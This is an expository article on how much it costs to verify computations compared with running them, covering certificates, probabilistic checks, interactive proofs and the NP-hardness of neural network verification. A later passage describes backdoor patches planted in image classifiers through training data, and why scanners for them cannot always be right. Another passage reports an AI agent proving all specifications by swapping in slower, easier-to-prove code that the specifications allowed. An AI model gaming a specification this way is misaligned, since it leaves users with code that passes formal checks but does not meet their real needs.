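# The cost of verifying a computation compared with performing it, and why safety-critical systems need the verification step

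## What it costs to perform, to prove and to check a computation

Verifying a computation means establishing that it meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it must do or must never do. Checking a result sometimes takes a small fraction of the time needed to compute it. In other cases it takes thousands of times longer, or no method is certain to finish. These differences matter most in safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls, railway signals and infusion pumps, where a wrong result can injure or kill people. Builders of these systems, and of systems that rely on machine learning, have to decide how much money and computing time to set aside for verification.

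Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example of where the costs arise. Given (30, 10, 20), a sorting program should return (10, 20, 30). *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* specifies sorting with two conditions: the output contains exactly the numbers of the input, in some order, and no entry is larger than the one after it. Without the first condition, a program that always returned (10, 10, 10) would pass. Tools for proving programs correct usually require a specification in two parts, which de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describe as a precondition on the input (here, that it is a list of numbers) and a postcondition on the output.

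### Three costs

A good sorting method puts a million numbers in order with about 20 million comparisons. A recipient who does not trust the program can confirm that the list is in order with 999,999 comparisons, but must also confirm that it contains the same numbers as the input. Without further help, that second check is about as hard as sorting the numbers again.

The program can help by keeping track of each number's position in the input as it moves the number, then returning the list of positions. In the small example, the list is (2, 3, 1), because 10 came from position 2, 20 from position 3 and 30 from position 1. This list is a certificate, which is extra data that lets someone else check a result. The recipient goes through it once and confirms that each position lies within the list and has not appeared before, and that the input has the corresponding output number at that position.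 The work is proportional to the length of the list.

Producing the evidence and checking it therefore both add work, often for different parties. The prover is the party or program that produces the evidence, and the checker is the one that tests it. Overhead is the work a computation takes with verification divided by the work it takes without. For a million numbers, the checker makes about four million simple tests on top of 20 million comparisons, giving an overhead of 1.2. That figure leaves out the prover's work, which is not negligible because carrying a position with every number roughly doubles the data the program has to move.

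A verifier is sound if it never approves something false, and complete if it approves everything true, given enough time. Soundness is essential but easy to achieve on its own, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The sorting checker is both sound and complete, because no list of positions will pass for a wrong output and a valid list always exists for a right one.

The recipient no longer has to trust the sorting program, but still has to trust the checker, the machine that runs it and the specification. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish its claim. Here it is small, since the checker in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* is fourteen lines long, short enough to be formally proved correct. The checker works for every sorting program because the certificate depends only on the definition of sorting, not on how a program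 sorts.

### Four jobs that share a name

Checking one output, as the recipient of the sorted list does, is one of four jobs that engineers call verification. It does not always need a certificate. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a way of comparing the numbers in two lists by algebra. From the input *a* and the output *b*, each with *N* entries, the checker forms the products

P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and Q(x) = (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N)

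and evaluates both at a random x. If the lists hold the same numbers, the two values always agree. If the program has returned (10, 10, 30) for (30, 10, 20), then at x = 5 the first product is −1,875 and the second −625, and the checker rejects. Two different products of this kind can agree at no more than N − 1 points. For a million numbers and a random choice among a billion billion points, the chance of missing an error is below one in a trillion. The checker gives up a sliver of soundness and spares the program the trouble of producing a certificate.

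A customer who rents a computer may also want to know whether the machine ran the agreed program on the agreed list at all. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, review the usual ways to check this and their weaknesses. Running the job on several machines helps only if the machines do not fail together, and auditing a small sample helps only if wrong outputs are fairly common. In the approach they survey, the prover records the run step by step and encodes the record so that the checker can detect a false one from a few randomly chosen places. Reading the whole record would take as much work as running the program. This kind of proof shows that the machine executed the sorting program faithfully, but not that the program is free of bugs.

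Such proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) studied zero-knowledge virtual machines, software that executes an ordinary program and generates a proof of the execution, in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*. On a suite of eight standard programs, including an integer sort, ordinary execution took milliseconds, while execution and proving in the virtual machines took seconds to hours.

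The most ambitious kind of verification is to prove that a property holds for all inputs. In 2013 de Gouw, de Boer and their collaborators tried this on TimSort, the default sorting routine of Python, Java and Android. TimSort splits a list into sorted stretches, called runs, and stores their lengths in a small array. Its designers chose the array's size by assuming that each run is longer than the next two together. But the code enforced this condition only near the end of the array, so an earlier run could break it, and some lists made the array overflow and the program crash. The group fixed the code by checking one more run, then verified the new version in a proof that took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them by hand.

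The difficulty of such a proof depends on the program as much as on the specification. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build formally verified software, included a library of sorted lists and dictionaries with 49 specifications. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 24 of them for the library's existing code, which finds entries by fast binary search. When it could also write the code, it used a slower insertion-based sort and a plain scan through the list, which are much easier to reason about, and proved all 49. None of the specifications limited the running time.

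A proof for all inputs also has a larger trusted base than it may seem. Strictly, it requires a verified processor, operating system and compiler, because a correct program can still go wrong on a faulty machine (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, *Certifying Algorithms*, 2010). Checking each output catches many of those faults and can take far less work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* compares two efforts on the same kind of compiler component, about 1,000 lines long. A full proof took roughly 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. Making the component issue a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks, but the guarantee covers only the runs that happen.

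Most software has neither a proof nor a checker, and its developers rely on testing it on sample inputs. For a sorting program, testing every possible order soon becomes impractical. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, which a computer can test in seconds. Twenty can be arranged in 2.4 billion billion orders, which would take 77 years at a billion tests a second. TimSort had been in use for more than a decade, and on billions of devices, before an attempt to prove it correct exposed a bug. Each test also needs a correct answer from another source. McConnell and colleagues note that a program that issues certificates can be tested on any input without one, because the checker can judge the result.

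### Bounds and interval arithmetic

Many computations in safety-critical systems start from quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as a sensor reading. The useful question is then how far the result can stray. A bound is a guaranteed lower or upper limit on a quantity under every allowed disturbance, and interval arithmetic, the simplest way of obtaining one, calculates with a lower and an upper limit in place of each number. If one quantity lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, their sum lies between 1 + 3 and 2 + 5:

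[1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]

Products need more care, because a negative number reverses the order. The method multiplies each limit of one interval by each limit of the other and keeps the smallest and the largest result. For [−1, 2] and [3, 5] the four products are −3, −5, 6 and 10, so

[−1, 2] × [3, 5] = [−5, 10]

The sum takes two additions instead of one, and the product takes four multiplications and a few comparisons instead of one multiplication. A computer must also round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, or the guarantee fails.

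Interval arithmetic is sound because the true value always lies within the computed limits, but a verifier built on it is generally not complete. If x lies in [0, 1], the method computes x − x as [−1, 1], although the answer is exactly 0, because it does not track that both intervals represent the same quantity. Wide intervals can also prevent a verifier from confirming that values are sorted. If readings of 10 and 20 are accurate to within 1, their intervals are [9, 11] and [19, 21], so their order is certain. If they are accurate only to within 6, the intervals are [4, 16] and [14, 26], which overlap, so a sound verifier cannot approve the order even if it is correct.

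The same arithmetic applies to training a machine learning model, which repeatedly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the training data may vary within limits, the resulting parameters may vary too. The reachable parameter set contains all the values that training could produce under the allowed changes to the data. An interval around each parameter can enclose that set, though the intervals usually also include values that training could not produce.

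### Who pays, and how often

A proof for all inputs needs to be done only once, as long as the program stays the same. After a software update, the proof may need repair, which repeats some of the work. With certificates, someone proves the checker correct once, but every run must produce and check its own evidence. A runtime monitor, a component that watches a system in operation and intervenes when it leaves its safe limits, also uses resources for as long as the system runs. For example, a monitor around a sorting program could check each output and, if it rejects one, pass the list to a slow and simple routine.

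Recurring checks can also require one-off work. In several of the systems that Walfish and Blumberg survey, the checker must do a lot of preparatory computation for each program, and it makes up for this by reusing the work over a batch of inputs. If the preparation takes as much computation as 1,000 runs and each check takes a tenth as much as a run, checking takes less total computation than repeating every run from the 1,112th run onward. If someone runs the program once a week, reaching that point takes more than 21 years.

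Different people may also pay for finding a proof and for checking it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes proofs for Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. The hardest proofs used more than 300 AI sub-agents in a single run. Lean took tens of seconds to load its libraries, then about 0.2 seconds to process a submitted piece of proof. The developer pays for the search, and anyone with the same files can recheck the finished proof for very little. That person must still trust the statement of the theorem, the permitted axioms and Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs.

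### What a ratio divides by

Verification burden is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with minimal testing. Some researchers want it published alongside every proof that an AI agent writes. It measures a program's development, whereas overhead measures its execution, so the two can differ widely. For example, a sorting program whose proof took ten times the effort of writing it has a verification burden of 10 but an overhead of 1, because the proof doesn't slow the finished program.

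The ratio of proof to code, even for a single program, depends on which lines are counted. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) gives line counts for a small program in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs written in it. The program performs topological sorting, which arranges tasks so that each comes after those it depends on. It has 19 lines of implementation, 18 of tests, 21 of specification and 94 of proof. The study reports a ratio of 3.1, which is specification and proof divided by implementation and tests. If the tests are left out, the ratio is about 6. The ratio of proof alone to implementation alone is about 5.

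Lines of proof are also a poor measure of effort, so person-years are preferable where a project has recorded them, as the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 did. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) reports 1,600 lines of proof for 500 lines of C, a ratio of 3.2. It argues that its method takes less work than the earlier TimSort proof, which needed some 5,000 manual steps, but lines and steps are different units. The 1,600 lines also prove only that the program handles its stored run lengths properly, and the paper leaves the proof that the list comes out sorted for later.

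## Mathematical results in which checking is cheaper than computing

Developers rarely know in advance how much effort it will take to prove a program correct, but for some problems they can work out beforehand how little it takes to check an answer. Factoring is a simple example. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, from 2 up to 89, while confirming the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Nobody has published a method that can factor suitably chosen 617-digit numbers, which protect many online payments, in a practical time, yet a laptop can multiply the factors together in microseconds.

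### Answers that come with short certificates

The factors of a number are both the answer and its certificate. The same is true in satisfiability problems, where a solver receives a logical formula such as

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

and looks for a way of setting each variable to true or false that makes the whole formula true. Three variables allow eight settings, and 100 variables allow about 10³⁰. Once the solver returns x = true, y = false and z = true, a checker only has to read the formula once and find something true in each bracket. The solvers in common use consist of highly optimised code that nobody has formally verified, according to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, but all of them return such a setting with a yes answer.

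Sometimes a checker needs more than the answer to verify it. A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a quantity within limits, where both involve only sums of multiples of the variables. Suppose a factory earns 3 per tonne on one product and 2 per tonne on another, and can make at most 4 tonnes in total and at most 3 tonnes of the first. If it makes x tonnes of the first and y of the second, it earns 3x + 2y. A solver recommends x = 3 and y = 1, for a profit of 11. From this answer alone, a checker can see that the plan respects the limits, but not that every other plan earns less.

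The solver can supply two multipliers as a certificate, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Doubling x + y ≤ 4 and adding x ≤ 3 gives

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11

The left side is the profit, so the two multipliers show that none of the infinitely many possible plans can earn more than 11. Such multipliers, called a dual solution, exist for every linear program that has a best answer.

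### NP, and whether finding is harder than checking

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes answer has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, and where the checker rejects every certificate if the answer is no. The question of whether a formula has a satisfying setting is in NP.

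In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300 users, and there are far too many sets to try. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly (NP) can also be solved quickly (P). It was still open when Fortnow published the post on 3 December 2026. He believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof.

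Nobody has proved that answering the questions in NP is harder than checking their certificates. A proof either way might not settle how much computation these problems take in practice. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or the classes could differ while solvers work well on the formulas people care about.

Theorists have also been wrong about the size of the gap between checking and computing. From 1999 many results rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that, for some fixed c > 0, every method for satisfiability with three literals per clause needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved this false with a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the method brings nothing new for some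 other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. It does not speed up practical work on formulas either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

The definition of NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. A solver can certify that a formula has no satisfying assignment by writing a proof whose steps are each easy to check, but the proof may be far longer than the formula. Whether short certificates always exist for "no" answers is another open question.

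### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in running a neural network, takes polynomial time, so the P versus NP problem is not relevant to it. Its result can also be checked quickly without a certificate. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a program returns their product as C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50.

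In the check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the checker draws a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. For r = (1, 1):

Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

A(Br) = (11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)

Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The second entries differ, so the checker rejects C. It has only multiplied matrices by single columns, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B.

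The column (0, 1) also exposes the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it, so the chance of a miss is one half. For any wrong C, this chance is at most one half. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. All possible columns r can be sorted into pairs that differ only in their jth entry. Within a pair, the ith entry of Dr changes by that nonzero amount, so it can be zero for at most one of the two columns. Each further round with a new random column at least halves the chance of a miss, so after 20 rounds it is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

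For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplication takes about 2 billion operations. One round of the check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, at about 2 million operations each. Twenty rounds therefore take about 120 million operations, or 6% of the work of multiplying. With 10,000 rows and columns, they take only 0.6%. Thirty rounds bring the chance of a miss below one in a billion. If the checker draws the entries of r from a million numbers instead of two, a single round brings the chance of a miss to one in a million.

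These probabilities depend only on the checker's random choices, so they hold even if an attacker designed the incorrect matrix C, as long as the attacker submitted it before the checker drew r. They also assume exact arithmetic. Most numerical programs round their results, so A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the machine allows. The checker must therefore tolerate small differences, and may miss small errors in C.

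Faster multiplication methods reduce the advantage of checking. For n × n matrices, the work of the standard method grows as n³ and that of the check as n². Bill Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how researchers lowered the exponent for multiplication to about 2.37 over several decades, before OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026 for matrices of complex numbers. An exponent close to 2 would have removed most of the check's advantage. But *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports on a later OpenAI preprint with a partly machine-checked proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. If the proof is correct, the check's advantage keeps growing with the size of the matrices.

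### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

Freivalds' checker works without any input from the program that did the multiplication. In an interactive proof, the checker sends the prover questions over several rounds, and its random choices make a false claim very unlikely to pass. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, is an example.

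Suppose a prover claims that exactly 3 of the 8 settings of x, y and z satisfy the formula (x or y) and z. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns the formula into a polynomial:

f(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

It equals 1 for every setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for the others, so the claim is that its eight values add up to 3. A checker could add eight values itself, but not the 10³⁰ values of a formula with 100 variables. The protocol therefore removes one variable per round.

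In the first round the prover adds up f over all four settings of y and z, keeps x as a variable, and sends the resulting polynomial, x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to the claimed total of 3, as they should. The checker then replaces x with a random number, say 5. It can use numbers other than 0 and 1 because a polynomial has a value at every number. At x = 5 the prover's polynomial equals 6, so the prover now has to show that f(5, y, z) adds up to 6 over the four settings of y and z.

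The prover next sends 5 − 4y. The checker confirms that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6. It then picks y = 3, which gives −7. In the last round the prover sends −7z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −7, and the checker picks z = 2, which gives −14. No variables remain, so the checker computes f(5, 3, 2) = (5 + 3 − 15) × 2 = −14 itself. This matches the value from the last round, so the checker accepts the claim.

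Now suppose the prover claims a total of 4. The correct polynomial, x + 1, would fail the first test, so the prover must send another, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. With the same random numbers, the exchange might continue as follows.

| Round | Correct polynomial | Polynomial sent | Random number | Correct value | Value the prover must defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | 2x + 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
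| 2 | 5 − 4y | 5 + y | 3 | −7 | 8 |
| 3 | −7z | 8z | 2 | −14 | 16 |

Every polynomial in the third column passes its test at 0 and 1. But at the end the checker computes f(5, 3, 2) = −14 and rejects the claim, because the prover needs this value to be 16.

The prover fails because two different straight lines cross at most once. The lines 2x + 1 and x + 1 meet only at x = 0, so any other choice of x leaves the prover with a new false claim about a smaller sum. If the checker had picked 0, the prover could have answered truthfully from then on, and the checker would have accepted the original false claim. The prover must therefore send each polynomial before it learns that round's random number. If the checker draws each number from a million possibilities, a false claim survives three rounds with probability at most three in a million.

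For a polynomial of this simple kind in 30 variables, the checker tests 30 straight lines and evaluates f once. A straightforward prover evaluates f about 2 billion times, compared with about 1 billion for counting alone. The protocol can also certify a total of zero, which means that no setting satisfies the formula. Interaction can thus make verification possible without a short written certificate. Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs exist for every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

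However, the prover's work doubles with every added variable. Walfish and Blumberg recount how this kind of exponential growth kept interactive proofs theoretical for decades. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues later designed a protocol that needs only polynomial work from the prover for computations expressed as certain kinds of circuits.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

One kind of probabilistically checkable proof is an encoded record of a program's run that a checker can test at a few random places. Walfish and Blumberg explain that the prover and the checker first translate the program into a circuit of simple logic gates. The prover runs the circuit and records the value on every wire. If the claimed output is wrong, any such record must contain an error, but the error may be at a single gate among billions, where a spot check would almost certainly miss it. The prover therefore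 encodes the record as a longer string, so that changing one wire's value changes the string in many places.

For example, an AND gate with inputs a = 1 and b = 1 has output c = 1. One way to encode these values is to write a 1 for each group of wires that contains an odd number of ones and a 0 for each other group. For the groups a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc, the string is 1110001. If the prover falsely records c = 0, the string becomes 1100110, which differs in four of the seven places.

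The checker does not have the correct string, so it tests whether the entries are consistent with each other. For example, the entry for ab must be 1 if exactly one of the entries for a and b is 1. Other entries hold products of wire values, which let the checker test a random selection of gates at once. If any gate is wrong, this test fails at least half the time, for the same reason that a random column exposes a wrong matrix.

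This encoding grows too fast to be practical, since 300 wires form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, shows that encodings of polynomial length exist, and a refined version of the theorem lets the checker read only three bits. A three-bit test can still miss a false proof about half the time, so the checker repeats it. The checker must also read the program's input and output, but it does far less work than one that reads an entire NP certificate.

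Even the shorter strings are usually too long to send, and a prover who knew which positions the checker would read could prepare answers to match. Some systems use several rounds of questions, as in sum-check. Others use cryptography, either to make the prover commit to the whole string before the checker chooses positions, or to encrypt the chosen positions so that the prover answers without knowing them. The cryptographic methods are sound only if the prover cannot break the cryptography.

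### Certifying algorithms

Translating a whole program into a circuit takes a lot of computation, and many problems don't require it. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate designed for that problem, as the sorting program does with its list of positions. The developers of LEDA, a software library for graphs and geometry, turned to this approach when they recognised that bugs could go unnoticed without a way to check each answer.

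LEDA tests whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet with no lines crossing. If the graph is planar, the certificate is such a drawing. Otherwise, it is one of two patterns inside the graph: five points with a separate path between every two of them, or two groups of three points with a separate path from each point to every point in the other group. To verify either pattern, a checker only has to trace the paths.

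The checker is sound because neither pattern can be drawn on a flat sheet without a crossing. It is complete because, by Kuratowski's theorem, every nonplanar graph contains one of the patterns. Soundness does not depend on the theorem, so a user who doubts the theorem can still trust every answer the checker accepts.

As with sorting, users need to trust only the small checker and what it depends on. But a checker that rejects an answer does not supply the right one, so a system that has to act at once also needs a safe fallback action.

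For some yes-or-no problems, nobody knows a concise certificate for one of the answers. A route that visits every point of a graph exactly once certifies that such a route exists, but listing all possible routes to show that none does is rarely practical. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* suggests translating the question into a logical formula and certifying that no setting of its variables makes it true. Someone must then prove the translation correct, and the certificate may still be very long.

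### What the prover pays for, and what the checker learns

The amount of work needed to produce a certificate varies a great deal. Common methods for solving linear programs produce the multipliers along the way, so this certificate takes almost no extra work. A prover in a general proof system has to encode a record of the whole computation for every run. That can be worthwhile when the customer has a weak computer and the provider has a powerful one. An organisation that owns both machines has to run the prover too, and should compare the total work with running the program twice.

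The guarantee also covers only one answer or one run. If a neural network controls a car's brakes, Freivalds' check can confirm the matrix products behind one output, and an interactive proof can confirm that the computer ran the specified network on the latest camera image. Both checks would pass even if the network, run as specified, failed to brake for a pedestrian.

A safety guarantee would have to cover every image the camera might take. A single image on which the network fails to brake is a short certificate that the network is unsafe. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that can prove no such image exists and is always short.

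## Mathematical results in which verification costs more than execution

Proving a claim about every input can take far more work than running the computation on one input, because there are more inputs than anyone could test. For example, one loop halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. Starting from 27, the loop takes 111 steps, which a laptop completes in microseconds. The Collatz problem is to determine whether the loop stops for every positive starting number, and mathematicians have been trying to solve it for more than 80 years.

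### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Results that Alan Turing proved in 1936 imply that no program can decide this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts on a given input. Another program, D, could then take the text of any program p and run H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs. H is therefore wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

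Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or that none has. For example, a checker that could decide whether any given program sorts every list correctly could also solve the halting problem. Given a program p and an input i, one can write a new program that runs p on i, discards the result, and then sorts its own list by a reliable method. The new program sorts correctly if p halts on i and never finishes otherwise, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether p halts on i.

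The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. People can still verify particular programs, as de Gouw, de Boer and their collaborators did with their corrected TimSort. Many tools are incomplete by design and sometimes return "unknown". Dafny and Lean rely on people or AI systems to supply the difficult parts of a proof.

Developers can also restrict the programs they write, for example by giving every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions so that every run ends. If a program has a fixed amount of memory and takes no further input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, so a tool can in principle follow it through all its states. But 20 bits of memory allow about a million states, and 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. So a question can be decidable, meaning that some method always answers it, and still take too long to answer.

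### Neural networks and their activation patterns

Many neural networks are feed-forward, meaning they have no loops and each layer of units passes its results only to later layers. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Evaluating the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a network with a million weights needs about two million operations for any input.

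A small example from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses three ReLUs to compute the larger of two numbers:

N(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1, and the specification requires the output never to exceed 1. Each unit is either on and outputs its sum, or off and outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the output is a sum of multiples of a and b, and finding its largest value is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

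| ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b) | ReLU(−b) | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | a ≥ b and b ≥ 0 | a | 1 |
| on | off | on | a ≥ b and b ≤ 0 | a | 1 |
| off | on | off | a ≤ b and b ≥ 0 | b | 1 |
| off | off | on | a ≤ b and b ≤ 0 | b | 0 |

Three units have 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, called activation patterns. The four patterns missing from the table can occur only when b = 0. The table already covers that case, so the network meets its specification.

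A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and in some networks all of them occur. For example, if each of n inputs between 0 and 1 feeds its own unit, ReLU(x − ½), any combination of units can be on. A solver that checks these patterns one by one may face 2ⁿ linear programs, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017). They wanted to verify aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so they designed a method that avoids splitting into cases when it can.

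### Why verifying a network is NP-complete

Verifying a network means checking whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output. This problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for verifying networks would therefore prove that P equals NP.

Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short certificate for every unsafe network. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used the activation pattern. An input that gives a forbidden output is the more obvious certificate, but they pointed out that the proof by Katz and colleagues had not ruled out inputs with too many digits to write down. Given the activation pattern, a checker only has to solve one linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with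 at most some fixed number of ReLUs, because the number of patterns is then bounded.

The other half of the proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula from the discussion of satisfiability:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

The proof needs formulas with three literals in each bracket, but the construction works in the same way. The network takes three numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

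N(x, y, z) = |x − ½| + |y − ½| + |z − ½| − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x − z) − ReLU(y + z − 1)

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, since |x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). The absolute value reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Each of the last three terms is a penalty for one bracket. When every input is 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the bracket is false and 0 if it is true.

The output can therefore reach 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every bracket is true. The setting x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 gives 3/2. With x = y = z = 1, the third bracket is false and the output is ½. If the specification forbids outputs of 3/2 or more, the network is unsafe exactly when some setting makes the formula true.

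A formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets becomes a network with 600 ReLUs in a single layer. Evaluating the network once takes a few thousand operations. Deciding whether its output can reach 50 requires determining whether any of the about 10³⁰ possible settings of the variables satisfies the formula.

The absolute values repair an error in the 2017 proof, which tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 with a different construction. Sälzer and Lange showed that this construction also allowed every number in between. They also proved that verification remains NP-complete when all weights and biases come from three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that verification is also in NP for every piecewise linear activation function.

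A safety case must show that no allowed input gives a forbidden output. Any logical formula can be encoded as a network that is safe in this sense exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If every safe network had a short certificate of its safety, every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short certificate too. Most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates always exist.

### Narrow networks, security properties and random noise

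Restricting a network's shape does not make verification much easier. A network's width is the largest number of units in any of its hidden layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even at width 4. At width 1 it takes polynomial time, and width 2 is an open problem.

The results also cover networks that run repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, as can happen when a network controls a machine. If the limit on repetitions is polynomial in the size of the network, verification is still NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, its value can be exponentially larger than its length, and no polynomial-time verification method exists, whether or not P equals NP. Without a limit, verification is undecidable.

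The proof constructs a network of width 4 that simulates any given program. The network stores a string of bits as the base-4 digits of one number, writing 1 for each zero and 3 for each one, so that 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. A ReLU network's output cannot jump as its input changes, but the gap between the digits 1 and 3 lets the network read a digit without a jump. One of its four numbers permanently flags any input that is not a valid string. Deciding whether the network ever reaches a certain output therefore amounts to solving the halting problem. The proof requires exact arithmetic with unlimited digits, whereas a network on a real computer has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one.

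Some properties are harder to verify than a limit on the output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several safety and security properties using the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". A lender, for example, may need to show monotonicity, meaning that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises, whatever the applicant's other details. Monotonicity is at the first level of the hierarchy, and verifying it for ReLU networks is as hard as proving that no input gives a forbidden output.

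An attacker who supplies training data can teach an image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a certain patch appears. A network has such a backdoor if some patch works for every image. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if each pixel of the patch has finitely many possible values. A backdoor scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to an ordinary network verifier therefore cannot always be right, unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most theorists think unlikely.

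Uncertainty about a network's parameters causes a different difficulty. If an input x passes through two units with unknown weights v and w, the result contains the product vwx, and linear programs cannot handle products of unknowns. Wurm considers networks whose parameters may lie anywhere within given intervals, such as those that could enclose a reachable parameter set. Deciding whether some choice of parameters gives a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This holds even for very narrow intervals and for networks without ReLUs, which a single linear program could verify if the parameters were known. The proof relies on using some parameters in two places, as image-processing networks commonly do. The complexity is unknown if each parameter has its own interval and appears only once.

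Another possibility is that hard networks are rare, and hard only because of the exact values of their weights. The simplex method for linear programs is an encouraging precedent. It takes exponentially many steps on some specially designed problems, but Spielman and Teng proved that small random changes to any problem make the expected number of steps polynomial. This approach, called smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the problem and then averages over random noise.

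Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studies neural networks whose weights and biases are chosen by an adversary between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised programs can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few theorists expect.

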